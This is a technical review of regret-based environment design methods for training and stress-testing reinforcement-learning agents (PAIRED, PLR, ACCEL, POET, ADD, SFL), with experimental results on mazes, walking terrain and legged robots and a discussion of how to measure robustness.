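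When the agent under test is frozen, the search doesn't need to reach an equilibrium. The adversary and the reference agent only have to find the largest gap between the reference agent's score and the tested agent's, but they may not manage that either. The adversary has to place dozens of objects before it learns whether any of them helped. Mediratta and colleagues found that the adversary often settled on a few designs too early, and that rewarding variety helped.

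### How the trained agents did in hard mazes

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on mazes that none of them had seen. They trained five agents with each method, each from a different random seed, and gave every agent ten attempts at each maze. In the maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, agents trained with a minimax adversary in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes in none. In another, called Maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18% of attempts and the other agents never did.

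These percentages are 20, 5 and 0 successes out of 50 in Labyrinth, and 9, 0 and 0 in Maze. Each agent made ten attempts, which are not independent evidence about its training method, so the effective sample size is closer to five than to fifty. All five minimax successes could have come from a single agent. Jaques and Dennis later wrote that only PAIRED ever solved the hardest mazes, which is true of Maze but not of Labyrinth.

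The results support regret as a score, but they don't show that a trained adversary is the best way to find levels with high regret. Jiang and colleagues compared PAIRED with simpler programs that generate mazes at random and keep those with the highest regret, estimated without a second agent. Over ten training runs per method, the simpler programs produced better agents in well under 250 million steps than PAIRED did in 3 billion.

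### When the highest regret cannot be reduced

The first theorem requires that a single policy can succeed on every solvable level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when no such policy exists. Its main example is a T-shaped maze in which the goal lies at the end of one arm, but the agent cannot see which. Choosing the right arm earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. The best policy for each particular maze goes to the correct side and earns 1. An agent that has to guess earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1, and training cannot lower it on both versions at once.

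Now suppose the design space also contains ordinary mazes, in which success earns at most 0.9 and failure earns 0, so regret can never exceed 0.9. At equilibrium, the adversary offers only T-mazes, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right. The agent guesses, and its largest regret is 1. No policy can achieve a lower maximum, so under minimax regret the agent's policy is as good as any other, even if it fails every ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation.

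They fix this by applying the rule repeatedly. The first pass finds a minimax-regret policy over all levels, along with the levels that the adversary uses against it. The second pass sets those levels aside and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret on the rest. It cannot change the agent's behaviour in any situation that could have arisen on the levels set aside, so the agent keeps its earlier results. Further passes do the same until no levels remain. The researchers prove that no pass raises the largest regret, either over all levels or among the remaining ones.

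Their program, ReMiDi, approximates this with a few passes of fixed length. After the first pass, it rejects any new level that looks to the agent exactly like one from an earlier pass. In an experiment that mixed T-mazes with ordinary mazes, a standard method that trained on the levels with the highest exact regret ended up using almost only T-mazes, and its agents did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes after its first pass, and its agents solved many more of the test mazes.

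A game with 64 levers gives an even clearer result. One lever is correct, and on some levels the agent can see which. Those levels pay 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. Levels with a hidden answer pay 10 or −10, so an agent that guesses loses 9.7 on average and has a regret of 19.7. Regret on a level with a visible answer is at most 2. The standard method therefore trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, where neither method did better than random guessing, which is correct 1 time in 64. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agents always pulled the correct lever, but the standard method's agents failed even though they only had to read the answer.

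Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce the problem, and they report that it has not caused much trouble on many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate, which happens to keep other levels in training. The researchers expect the problem to grow as estimates improve and environments become more complex. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level, which is easy in a small maze but much harder elsewhere.

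The same problem can spoil a stress test. Suppose a frozen agent guesses in every T-maze and also fails on a four-room maze that it could learn to solve. The T-mazes have a regret of 1 and the four-room maze about 0.93. A search that always moves towards higher regret will fill its report with T-mazes, perhaps thousands that differ only in irrelevant walls, and may never reach the four-room maze. PAIRED's estimate wouldn't filter out the T-mazes either, because it uses the reference agent's best return. If the reference agent also guesses but gets four attempts, it finds the goal at least once 94% of the time.

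A tester can borrow the idea behind ReMiDi by setting aside levels that the agent cannot tell apart but that require different actions, then searching the rest. The tester can also compare the agent with the best policy that sees only what the agent sees. If the goal in T-mazes is equally often on the left and on the right, that policy scores 0 on average, and so does guessing. If the goal is on the left in 90% of T-mazes, always going left scores 0.8 on average, so guessing becomes a weakness that training can fix. Whether a failure is fixable can therefore depend on how often each level occurs, and minimax regret was meant to avoid the need for that information.

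Choosing the reference agent therefore involves a tradeoff. A reference agent that sees the whole maze can solve the long corridor in the four-maze example and expose the tested agent's failure there. But it also sees where the goal is in every T-maze, so the tested agent compares poorly just because it lacks that information. A reference agent with the same narrow view as the tested agent gives a fairer comparison, but it is more likely to share the tested agent's weaknesses.

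## How does the search move through the space of possible environments?

A program can use regret to rank the levels it has already tried, but it must still choose the next one from an enormous number of candidates. It can train a network to build levels, draw levels at random and keep the best, edit levels that have scored well, or evolve levels and agents together. Researchers developed all four approaches to train agents, so a tester with a frozen agent has to adapt them.

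### Training a network to build levels

PAIRED's adversary builds a maze one object at a time, then gets a single reward, the estimated regret, for the whole maze. The next update makes every placement in a high-regret maze a little more likely.

Mediratta and colleagues explain why the adversary's task is hard to learn. If two walls out of 50 caused the agent's failure, the update also reinforces the other 48. Both agents keep learning, so a maze that earned a high reward earlier may earn nothing later. The adversary can also try only a tiny share of the possible mazes.

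The adversary tends to settle on a few designs too early. One sign of this is that its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the available placements, collapses during training. In one maze task, the mazes also became steadily emptier.

Mediratta and colleagues tried two main fixes. The first, an entropy bonus, rewards all three networks for keeping their choices varied. The second, behavioural cloning, penalises the tested agent for choosing different actions from the reference agent. It is meant for cases like the race track, where the tested agent had fallen behind and never caught up. In the two-way version, the reference agent also copies the tested agent. The table gives average results on 12 test mazes and 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits.

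| Training method | Mazes solved (trained with 25 walls) | Mazes solved (trained with 0–60 walls) | Return on race tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% | 21% | 26 |
| With entropy bonus | 45% | 52% | 498 |
| With one-way cloning | 18% | 49% | 129 |
| With bonus and one-way cloning | 59% | 47% | 386 |
| With bonus and two-way cloning | 39% | 45% | 641 |
| Rival method without a learned generator | 64% | 61% | 531 |

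The entropy bonus helped in all three tasks, but the best combination was different each time, so a tester would have to find it by experiment for each new environment. The researchers also tuned their settings on three of the test mazes and three of the test tracks, so the results probably overstate the tuned methods' performance slightly.

If the agent under test is frozen, the adversary's task is easier because only the reference agent still changes. The entropy bonus is still useful, but cloning is not, because a frozen agent cannot learn to copy the reference agent, and a reference agent that copied the frozen one would erase the difference the adversary searches for.

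Other researchers have tried to give the adversary more to learn from. In hierarchical environment design, an upper-level program chooses an environment, a lower-level agent trains in it, and the upper-level program learns from the agent's progress. Each example of that progress requires a full round of training, so the upper-level program has few to learn from. SHED, a method of this type, adds synthetic examples produced by a generative model. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) instead gives the generator feedback more often than once per finished environment.

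### Random proposals with a memory

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) does without a trained generator. It draws levels at random and keeps the most useful ones. The version that Jiang and colleagues call robust PLR repeats these steps:

1. Toss a weighted coin to decide between a new level and an old one.
2. For a new level, draw it at random, run the agent on it without training, and calculate a score. Store the level if its score is high enough to earn a place in the memory.
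3. For an old level, pick one from the memory, favouring high scores. Run the agent, train it on the result, and update the score.

In the maze experiments, the memory held 4,000 levels and the coin was fair.

The score has to stand in for regret, and PLR has no reference agent. It uses the agent's own value network instead, which predicts at every step how much return is still to come. The *positive value loss* measures how far the agent did better than this prediction:

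score = (1/*T*) × Σₜ max(0, Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ × δₖ), with δₖ = *rₖ* + γ*V*(*sₖ*₊₁) − *V*(*sₖ*)

Here *T* is the length of the episode, *V* is the value network's prediction, and the inner sum runs from step *t* to the end. δₖ is the surprise at step *k*, which is positive when the reward plus the new prediction exceeds the old prediction. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, makes later surprises count for less. With the settings used in the mazes, a surprise 20 steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

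If γ and λ are both set to 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the inner sum is the return from step *t* onwards minus the return predicted at step *t*. An agent that was predicted to earn 0.2 and earns 0.9 contributes 0.7, while one that was predicted to earn 0.9 and earns nothing contributes zero, because the formula counts negative differences as zero. The original PLR counted both positive and negative differences, which, according to Jiang and colleagues, could favour policies with erratic results.

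This score makes sense in training, because a level on which the agent sometimes does better than predicted is one where it has found something worth learning. But it is a poor measure of failure. If an agent always fails in a maze, its value network learns to predict failure there, and the maze scores zero, just as an impossible maze would. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy. They also tried comparing the prediction with the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level, which removes some of the bias but still cannot identify a solvable level on which the agent has never succeeded.

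Why does robust PLR throw away the training data from new levels? Random levels favour a policy that does well on average, while high-regret levels favour one with a small worst-case regret, and an agent that trains on both ends up with a compromise. Jiang and colleagues treat the two sources of levels as two teachers. They prove that, at equilibrium, the agent's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable one by at most

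2 × (range of possible returns) × (share of training levels that are random).

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half of the training levels are random, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. With one random level in ten, the bound is 0.2, and with none it is zero. The proof assumes an equilibrium and a teacher that finds the levels with the highest regret, but a memory of random levels may not contain them.

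In the car-racing task, robust PLR trained its agents on only half of the episodes it ran, but they did significantly better on the Formula One tracks than agents trained with the original PLR.

Jiang and colleagues were surprised by how well random proposals worked in both tasks. They suggest that regret may depend on only a few features of a level, in which case random draws would hit useful combinations fairly often. But they stress that the method depends completely on what its generator proposes. For example, a neat cross of four rooms is so rare among random mazes that it is unlikely to enter the memory.

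PLR loses most of its adaptivity when the agent is frozen. During training, its memory of past levels helps because a level that was too hard earlier may later be the right difficulty. A frozen agent doesn't change, and its past results don't affect which new levels PLR draws. The method then amounts to random testing with a ranked list of the worst results, though replaying the listed levels can show which failures are repeatable.

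### Editing levels that already score high

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which keeps PLR's memory but changes where new levels come from. After training the agent on a stored maze, the program makes five random edits to a copy. Each edit adds or removes a wall or moves the goal. The program then runs the agent on the copy without training, and stores the copy if its positive value loss is high enough. The original maze may stay in the memory too. Some new levels still come from the generator, but in the standard version these are empty rooms, so all complexity comes from editing.

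ACCEL relies on levels usually having similar regret when they differ by only a few edits. This cannot always be true, since a single wall in the only doorway turns a hard maze into an impossible one. But ACCEL discards the edits that fail, so it needs only enough good neighbours around each good level to continue the search.

In a small example of how edits accumulate, the agent has to cross a seven-by-seven grid, and touching lava ends the episode. One level began with a direct path to the goal. Edits added lava on both sides until only a corridor was left, then narrowed the corridor, and finally filled it in, so the agent had to find a way around.

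Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested how hard one maze's descendants were for the agent. They saved the agent after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 training updates, and ran these four versions on the maze's 27th, 45th, 53rd and 63rd generations. All four solved generation 27, but the earliest version had the highest positive value loss on it, so it had the most left to learn. By generation 63, only the two most experienced versions still earned a high return. The maze had become harder as the agent improved, although the researchers had not defined what makes a maze hard.

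One ancestor can also have very different descendants. In three edited versions of another maze, the agent's view at the start is nearly the same. In the first it can reach the goal by going up or left, in the second the goal is on the left, and in the third the way left is blocked. An agent that has memorised one route therefore fails on at least one of the three versions.

The resulting agents succeeded in 90% of attempts on 12 test mazes, compared with 71% for robust PLR, 62% for random mazes and 39% for PAIRED. In mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than any they had trained on, they reached the goal in 53% of attempts, compared with 25% for PLR. At 101 by 101 tiles, they succeeded in 8% of attempts, compared with 4% for PLR. Each result comes from five training runs.

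These maze percentages are probably too high for all methods. Mediratta and colleagues measured 61% for ACCEL and 21% for PAIRED on the same types of maze. They point out that the earlier evaluation ran several episodes in parallel, which favoured short episodes, and short episodes in a maze are successes because failed attempts last until the step limit. The ranking of the methods may well stay the same after correction, since this bias affected all of them.

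Parker-Holder and colleagues also checked that the edits themselves were responsible. In shorter training runs that started from random mazes, agents solved 79% of the test attempts with editing, but 58% when the same number of new random mazes replaced the edited ones. When a neural network trained to choose high-scoring edits made the changes, agents solved 74%, no better than with random edits.

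The other main test was BipedalWalker, in which a simulated two-legged robot crosses terrain with stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. Eight numbers control the terrain. The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. ACCEL agents averaged 203 over six courses and ten training runs, compared with 103 for PLR, 61 for random terrain and −3 for PAIRED. On the Hardcore course, ACCEL scored 236 without having trained on that course specifically, compared with 239 for an agent trained directly on it for a billion steps.

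Starting with easy terrain mattered a great deal here. When ACCEL edited random terrain instead, its average fell to 141. In the mazes, starting from random levels made almost no difference. Parker-Holder and colleagues suspect that random terrain includes so many courses useless for learning that agents learn to stand still, which avoids the penalty for falling.

Mediratta and colleagues combined ACCEL's edits with PAIRED's comparison between two agents. The combination did worse than ACCEL in both the mazes and the walking terrain, which suggests that positive value loss was the better score for choosing training levels. However, positive value loss misses levels that the agent consistently fails, and this is a much greater problem when testing a frozen agent than in training. A tester using ACCEL's edits should therefore score levels with a reference agent, or with a path-finding program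 where one exists.

The starting levels also have to change. ACCEL can begin with empty rooms because a new agent fails even in those. A competent frozen agent solves every empty room and every room with a few walls, so these levels have almost no regret and can't guide the search. The search would do better to start from the random levels with the highest regret.

Editing can also make the memory too uniform. In the lava task, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a small memory without random levels to a larger one that kept receiving some. In the small memory, more of the highest-scoring levels descended from ten ancestors, and the agents trained on it did worse. A tester could similarly end up with hundreds of failures that are all variants of one weakness.

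### Evolving levels and agents in pairs

ACCEL trains a single agent for all levels. POET, an earlier method that Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, gives each level its own agent. It starts with one pair, a flat course and an untrained walker, and keeps up to 20 pairs at a time. Each agent trains only on its own course. At regular intervals, the program creates new courses as follows:

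1. Choose as parents the courses whose agents score at least 200, which usually means they can reach the end.
2. Make 512 altered copies, and give each a clone of its parent's agent.
3. Discard every copy on which the clone scores below 50 or above 300, because it is too hard or too easy.
4. Rank the remaining courses by novelty.
5. Go down the ranking, try the agents from all other courses on each new one, and keep the best. If the score is still between 50 and 300, admit the course, up to a fixed number per round.

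When there are more than 20 courses, the program drops the oldest. Novelty is the average distance between a course and its five nearest neighbours, past or present:

novelty = (1/5) × Σ ‖*e* − *eⱼ*‖

where *e* is the list of numbers that describes the new course and *eⱼ* describes neighbour *j*. A course with the widest pits so far therefore ranks above one that resembles twenty others. This pushes the search into new parts of the design space, but it measures only differences in the settings. Two courses with very different settings may still require the same way of walking.

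The limits of 50 and 300 are specific to this task and had to be chosen by hand. They don't guarantee that a course is solvable, since a walker could score over 50 by covering half the course and stopping in front of an impassable pit. A course is proven solvable only when its agent meets Wang and colleagues' definition of success, which is reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

POET also transfers agents between existing courses. It regularly tests each agent on all the other agents' courses, both as it is and after one training update there. An agent that does better than the course's current agent replaces it. In each of three runs, courses went through about 19,000 rounds of these tests, and around half led to a replacement.

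In one case, transferring a clone of a walker to another course and back produced a better gait than continued training on the original flat course. The original walker had learned to shuffle along on its knees, which worked well enough on flat ground. At iteration 400, its clone moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, it returned to the flat course and replaced the kneeling walker. With further training it reached a score of 349, while the kneeling walker, given the same amount of training, reached only 309 and never stood up.

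Wang and colleagues then tested whether their agents could have learned the same courses in a simpler way. First they trained new agents directly on five hard courses, using POET's own training method. At each update, this method runs 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifts the network towards the ones that did best. They made five attempts per course, with up to 16,000 updates each. The best score on each course was between 13.6 and 39.6, while POET's agents had scored over 230 on all five. The directly trained agents typically walked up to the first serious obstacle and stopped, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling.

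The researchers also compared POET with a preplanned curriculum, using 18 target courses in three grades of difficulty and making five attempts at each. In the curriculum, an agent began on flat ground and moved to a slightly harder course whenever it scored 200, with each setting rising in small steps towards the target. The agent had as many training updates as POET had spent on the target and its line of ancestors. The curriculum often solved courses in the lowest grade but failed on those in the upper two, and it stopped further from the target as the grade rose.

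In a third comparison, with transfers switched off, POET solved no courses in the hardest grade, which requires stumps of at least 2.4 units, pits of at least 6 and a roughness of at least 4.5. The original Hardcore course has stumps of up to 2 units, pits of up to 3 and a roughness of up to 1.

These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because the researchers chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved. The results show that POET reaches courses that simpler methods miss. But POET can't be aimed at a course chosen in advance, so they don't show how many courses the simpler methods could solve that POET would never reach. Every obstacle in POET's courses also has maximum settings, so even an endless run would eventually use up the space of possible courses. Enhanced POET, its 2020 successor, draws terrain with a more flexible generator.

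POET's agents could help someone test a frozen agent, since each serves as a reference agent for its own course. A tester could run POET without the frozen agent, collect the courses that at least one of POET's agents has solved, and then run the frozen agent on all of them. Any failure would be on a course that an agent with the same body can complete. A tester who wanted the search to respond to the frozen agent's weaknesses could generate new courses only from those that the frozen agent fails.

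### How much computing did ACCEL save?

Parker-Holder and colleagues argue that ACCEL creates levels as complex as POET's with a small fraction of the computing. They give that fraction as less than 0.05% in their introduction and less than 0.5% in their results. The two methods' step counts show which is right. A POET run lasted up to 25,200 iterations, with up to 20 agents, 512 trial runs per update and at most 2,000 steps per run:

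25,200 × 20 × 512 × 2,000 ≈ 5.2 × 10¹¹ steps.

ACCEL used 2.07 × 10⁹ steps, about 0.4% of POET's total before counting transfers. In each of POET's roughly 19,000 rounds, up to 19 visiting agents each made an update of 512 runs. These transfers add at most 3.7 × 10¹¹ steps, which lowers ACCEL's share to about 0.23%. For the share to be 0.05%, POET would have needed over 4 × 10¹² steps. Many of POET's runs also ended early because the walker fell, so its real total was smaller than this estimate. Therefore 0.5% is plausible, and 0.05% is almost certainly a slip. ACCEL's direct comparison with POET used longer training runs, which would raise ACCEL's share to between 0.4% and 0.7%.

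Even so, the saving is more than a hundredfold, but POET's agents each practised on one fixed course, whereas ACCEL's agents met a new arrangement of obstacles every time. ACCEL's memory filled up with courses in POET's hardest grade, yet its agents solved only 12% of new courses drawn from that grade, compared with 1% for PLR's agents. Parker-Holder and colleagues also reconstructed the settings of six of POET's hardest courses. Nine of the ten ACCEL agents solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts, but average success ranged from zero to 12%. A tester who wants proof that very hard levels are solvable may still need specialists like POET's.

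### Steering a diffusion model towards high regret

*Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADD, a method that generates whole levels while keeping the variety of random proposals. ADD uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing a little of the noise at a time. ADD trains this model on random levels before the agent starts learning, and doesn't train it again.

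To steer the diffusion model, ADD trains a second network, the *environment critic*, to predict from a level's parameters how likely the agent is to earn each possible return. ADD estimates regret as the average of the best predicted returns minus the average of all of them. It also uses the critic to find which changes to the parameters would raise this estimate, and nudges the unfinished level in that direction at every step as the diffusion model removes noise. The agent trains on the finished levels, the critic learns from the results, and the cycle repeats.

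The aim is to draw each level with a probability proportional to

exp(ω × regret),

where ω sets the strength of the steering. With ω = 10 and exact regret, the four-room maze from the earlier table (regret 0.88) would appear about 5,400 times as often as the open grid (0.02). The long corridor (0.78) would still appear about a third as often as the four rooms. A search that always picked the highest regret would never get to the corridor. Chung and colleagues report that agents trained in this way did better on unfamiliar mazes and terrain than those trained with earlier methods.

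ADD estimates regret by comparing the agent's usual results with its own best results, so it shares a weakness with positive value loss. If the agent fails on a whole region of similar levels, the critic confidently predicts failure and estimated regret is close to zero. But the critic can instead steer the model towards levels where the agent is predicted to get a chosen return. A tester could ask for levels on which a frozen agent is likely to score very little, then use a reference agent to remove the impossible ones.

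Some recent methods, such as that of Monette and colleagues, only improve the choice among known levels and do not generate new ones. Someone testing a frozen agent would still have to find new levels another way.

### Choosing a method for a frozen agent

The suggestions in the last column follow from how each method works. They are adaptations of training methods, and the experiments above did not test them.

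| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss | How to use it on a frozen agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned generator (PAIRED) | A reference agent, long training and a well-tuned entropy bonus | Designs that the generator gave up on early, and weaknesses that both agents share | Train the generator and the reference agent, keep the entropy bonus and leave out cloning |
| Random proposals with a memory (PLR) | A random generator and a score | Layouts that the generator rarely draws | Treat it as random testing with a ranked list, and replay the worst levels to confirm failures |
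| Editing (ACCEL) | A set of small edits, and similar regret among neighbouring levels | Isolated failures, and weaknesses unrelated to those of the first few ancestors | Start from random levels with high regret, and score edits with a reference agent or a solver |
| Populations (POET) | Many agents, a lot of computing, and score limits suited to the task | Courses that no specialist learns to solve | Run the agent on every course that a specialist has solved |
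| Guided diffusion (ADD) | Many random levels for pre-training, and a critic that predicts returns | Levels unlike those in pre-training, and regions where the agent always fails | Train the critic on the agent's results, request levels with low predicted returns, and check that they are solvable |

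## Does training on the environments found make agents robust?

The researchers who developed PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL all reported that their agents handled unfamiliar levels better than agents trained on random ones. Later papers often assume this. *TRACED* (2025), for example, credits robust PLR with more robust generalisation than domain randomisation or the original PLR. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts heuristic methods for adapting levels with minimax-regret methods, which have robustness guarantees.

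Those guarantees depend on reaching an equilibrium and on using true regret, which practical methods can only estimate. Monette and colleagues also point out that methods which sample and rank levels, such as PLR, have not been proven to converge. Robustness therefore has to be tested experimentally, and two later comparisons report much less favourable results than the original papers. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the established methods against one of their own. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained five simulated four-legged robots with fourteen existing methods and variants.

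### How researchers measure robustness

The simplest measure is the average success rate on random levels from the training generator, but it can hide serious weaknesses. An agent that always solves 95% of levels and never solves the rest has the same average as one that solves every level 95% of the time.

Most of the early papers tested agents on held-out levels, such as ACCEL's 12 test mazes. The agent has not trained on these levels, and people usually design them by hand. Rutherford and colleagues object that such levels are arbitrary, and point out that a handful of designed mazes doesn't test the central claim that the agents cope with the worst solvable levels.

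Rutherford and colleagues propose measuring conditional value at risk (CVaR), an agent's average success rate on a given fraction of levels where it does worst. If an agent's success rates on ten levels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, its overall average is 0.76, but its CVaR for the worst 20% is 0.2, the average of 0.4 and 0. They draw 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and calculate CVaR for various fractions. Each agent is therefore evaluated on its own worst levels, which may differ from another agent's.

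CVaR still depends on the generator. A layout that appears once in nine billion random mazes, like the cross of four rooms, will almost certainly be missing from a sample of 10,000, so an agent with a perfect CVaR could still fail on it.

### Why the worst levels look worse than they are

Picking the worst levels introduces a bias. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on each of 2,000 levels, and a tester runs four episodes per level. The levels are equally hard, so the CVaR for the worst quarter should be 0.5.

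By chance, the agent will fail all four episodes on about one level in 16, or 125 levels, and succeed exactly once on another 500. The worst-looking 500 levels will therefore include the 125 without a success and 375 with one, which gives

(125 × 0 + 375 × 0.25) / 500 ≈ 0.19.

Gilewicz and colleagues got the same figure in a simulation. The tester has only collected the agent's unluckiest results, which makes the agent seem to have a serious weakness. Selecting a smaller fraction of levels makes the bias worse. With the same agent and ten episodes per level, the worst 1% of levels would appear to have a success rate of about 0.09.

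The remedy is to rank the levels on one set of episodes and score them on another. Gilewicz and colleagues run every level in two separate passes of four episodes each. They find the worst quarter in the first pass and take its success rate from the second, then swap the passes and average the two results. Bad luck that helps put a level in the worst quarter in one pass doesn't carry over to the other. In the simulation, this estimate was 0.49, close enough to 0.5 for chance to explain the difference. Rutherford and colleagues do much the same by rerunning the agent on the levels that came out worst.

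Fresh episodes can leave a smaller error in the opposite direction. Suppose the agent always fails on 500 of the 2,000 levels and succeeds half the time on the other 1,500. In the first pass, it will also fail all four episodes on about 94 of the better levels, and the tester cannot tell these apart from the 500 bad ones. A worst quarter chosen from these 594 levels will contain about 79 of the better ones, so the agent's success rate on that quarter in the second pass will be about 0.08, although the true CVaR is zero. Running more episodes per level reduces this error.

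Fresh episodes are even more important for an adaptive search, because it tries many levels and reports only the most extreme results. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every level will fail four times in a row on about one level in 10,000. A search that runs four episodes on each of 10,000 levels will therefore find one such level on average and report it as a complete failure. If the search also edits the worst levels it finds, it may waste many more episodes on variants of a level where the agent was merely unlucky. The tester should rerun every reported failure, but should not use the reruns to choose which levels to report.

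### Estimates that favour levels the agent can solve

Rutherford and colleagues built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot uses laser range readings to reach a goal on a cluttered map of 11 by 11 metres. They first found that, with four robots, the established methods PLR and ACCEL did no better than training on random levels.

To find out why, the researchers examined how these methods score levels. They took the best agent that PLR had trained on the single-robot version and collected 2,500 random levels, 250 from each tenth of the range of success rates. For each level, they calculated the two usual estimates of regret: positive value loss and the estimate based on the agent's best return so far.

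If only success counts and every level is solvable, regret is 1 minus the success rate, so a good estimate should fall as success rises. But the estimate based on the best return rose slightly. Positive value loss was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn from a level, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered ranked alongside the useful ones. The researchers suspect that the value network's errors are the cause. The robot sees only part of the map, so the network predicts returns poorly, and both scores depend on its predictions.

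### Sampling for learnability

Their alternative is a score called learnability, which they take from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. If the agent's success rate on a level is *p*, then

learnability = *p* × (1 − *p*).

Learnability is the agent's success rate on a level, which gives it something to learn from, multiplied by its failure rate, which is the room left for improvement. It is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and zero on levels that the agent always or never solves. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) shows that two algorithms commonly used to train language models get no update from questions with zero learnability. It also gives a correction for small samples. An estimate from ten attempts is 10% too low on average, and multiplying it by 10/9 removes the bias. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses learnability to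 monitor both the levels a method has stored and the random ones it draws.

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) uses this score to choose training levels. In JaxNav, it draws 5,000 random levels after every 50 training updates, runs the agent on them without training, and keeps the 100 with the highest learnability. The agent trains on these until the next draw. In the maze task, half of the training levels remain random.

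Rutherford and colleagues also recorded which levels each method kept. The table gives averages over the whole of training, from three runs per method.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| PLR's memory (positive value loss) | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR's memory (best return so far) | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL's memory (positive value loss) | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
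| ACCEL's memory (best return so far) | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| SFL's selection | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the levels stored by PLR and ACCEL were hardly more useful than randomly drawn ones. The agents spent most of their training on levels they could already solve.

The researchers compared SFL with domain randomisation and several versions of PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with four robots, and mazes with 60 walls. They also compared it with domain randomisation and PLR in games whose rules come from a database of three million rule sets, but left out ACCEL because it cannot edit a fixed database. When each method was judged on its agents' worst levels, SFL did best in both single-robot JaxNav and the mazes. All methods had similar averages over all random levels in single-robot JaxNav, and similar results on hand-designed mazes. SFL also outperformed the other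 methods in four-robot JaxNav and the rule-based games.

The researchers used the single-robot task to test whether the problem was regret itself or the way it was estimated. They replaced SFL's score with the failure rate, 1 − *p*, and drew only solvable levels, for which this score is close to true regret. It worked about as well as learnability. When the draws included impossible levels, the failure rate worked badly because those levels scored highest. Replacing the usual score in PLR and ACCEL with learnability also improved their agents. So in this task regret was a sound target, but the estimates of it were inaccurate.

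Part of SFL's benefit came from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves. A version that treated all remaining levels as equally good still beat PLR and ACCEL in the single-robot task, though by less than full SFL did.

One reason for caution is that Rutherford and colleagues were testing their own method, partly in their own simulator, although they used fewer tuning runs for it in JaxNav (60) than for PLR (90) or ACCEL (270). In the four-robot task, they also gave every method the same number of updates rather than the same computing time, and an SFL run took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL. SFL needs a fast simulator to run its extra episodes, and learnability applies only to tasks that end in success or failure. In mazes with at most 30 walls, all the methods performed about equally well.

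In the rule-based games, the tasks SFL selected also had fewer rules than average throughout training. Some of its advantage there could therefore have come from training on easier tasks rather than from how SFL selected them. The experiment did not control for this.

### Fourteen training methods on five robots

Gilewicz and colleagues included such controls. They trained five simulated robots: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and Wrocław University of Science and Technology's W01-TEK. They trained each robot with fourteen methods and five random seeds per method, for a total of 350 runs. A level is a patch of ground described by eight numbers, such as the slope, the height of the steps and the width of the gaps. The robot succeeds if it doesn't fall and ends up at least a metre from its starting point (the required distance varies with the robot's size). Its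 controller cannot see the terrain.

The researchers varied difficulty by shrinking all of a level's features towards flat ground. They tested every agent on random levels at a quarter, half and full difficulty, and on a held-out suite of stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks. Four test sets and five robots give 20 comparisons. In each, the "top group" is the method with the best average and every method not significantly worse than it.

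No method was in all 20 top groups. A hand-designed terrain curriculum, standard in training legged robots, appeared most often, in 13. It assigns each set of 32 simulated robots a random terrain and a difficulty between 0 and 10. The difficulty goes up by one when at least half of the set succeeds, and goes down when the robots cover too little ground. ACCEL was in 11 top groups, and PAIRED was in one, for Spot. Domain randomisation at full difficulty and robust PLR were in none.

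Results differed greatly between robots. A version of PAIRED in which the two agents imitate each other had the highest success rate on held-out terrain with Spot, at 23.2%. With Go2, it hardly learned to walk and succeeded 0.1% of the time.

### Easy levels or adaptive choice?

The controls are two versions of domain randomisation that do not use the agent's results. One draws random levels and scales them down to a tenth of full difficulty. The other scales each level down by a random amount, so the levels range from nearly flat to full difficulty. The table shows average success rates for Go1.

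| Training method | Difficulty of training levels | Adapts to the agent? | Random levels (quarter difficulty) | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Full | No | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Easy randomisation | One tenth | No | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Mixed randomisation | Anything up to full | No | 61.2% | 42.5% |
| Robust PLR | Full | Yes | 45.9% | 38.3% |
| PLR's memory with learnability as the score | Full | Yes | 45.1% | 40.5% |
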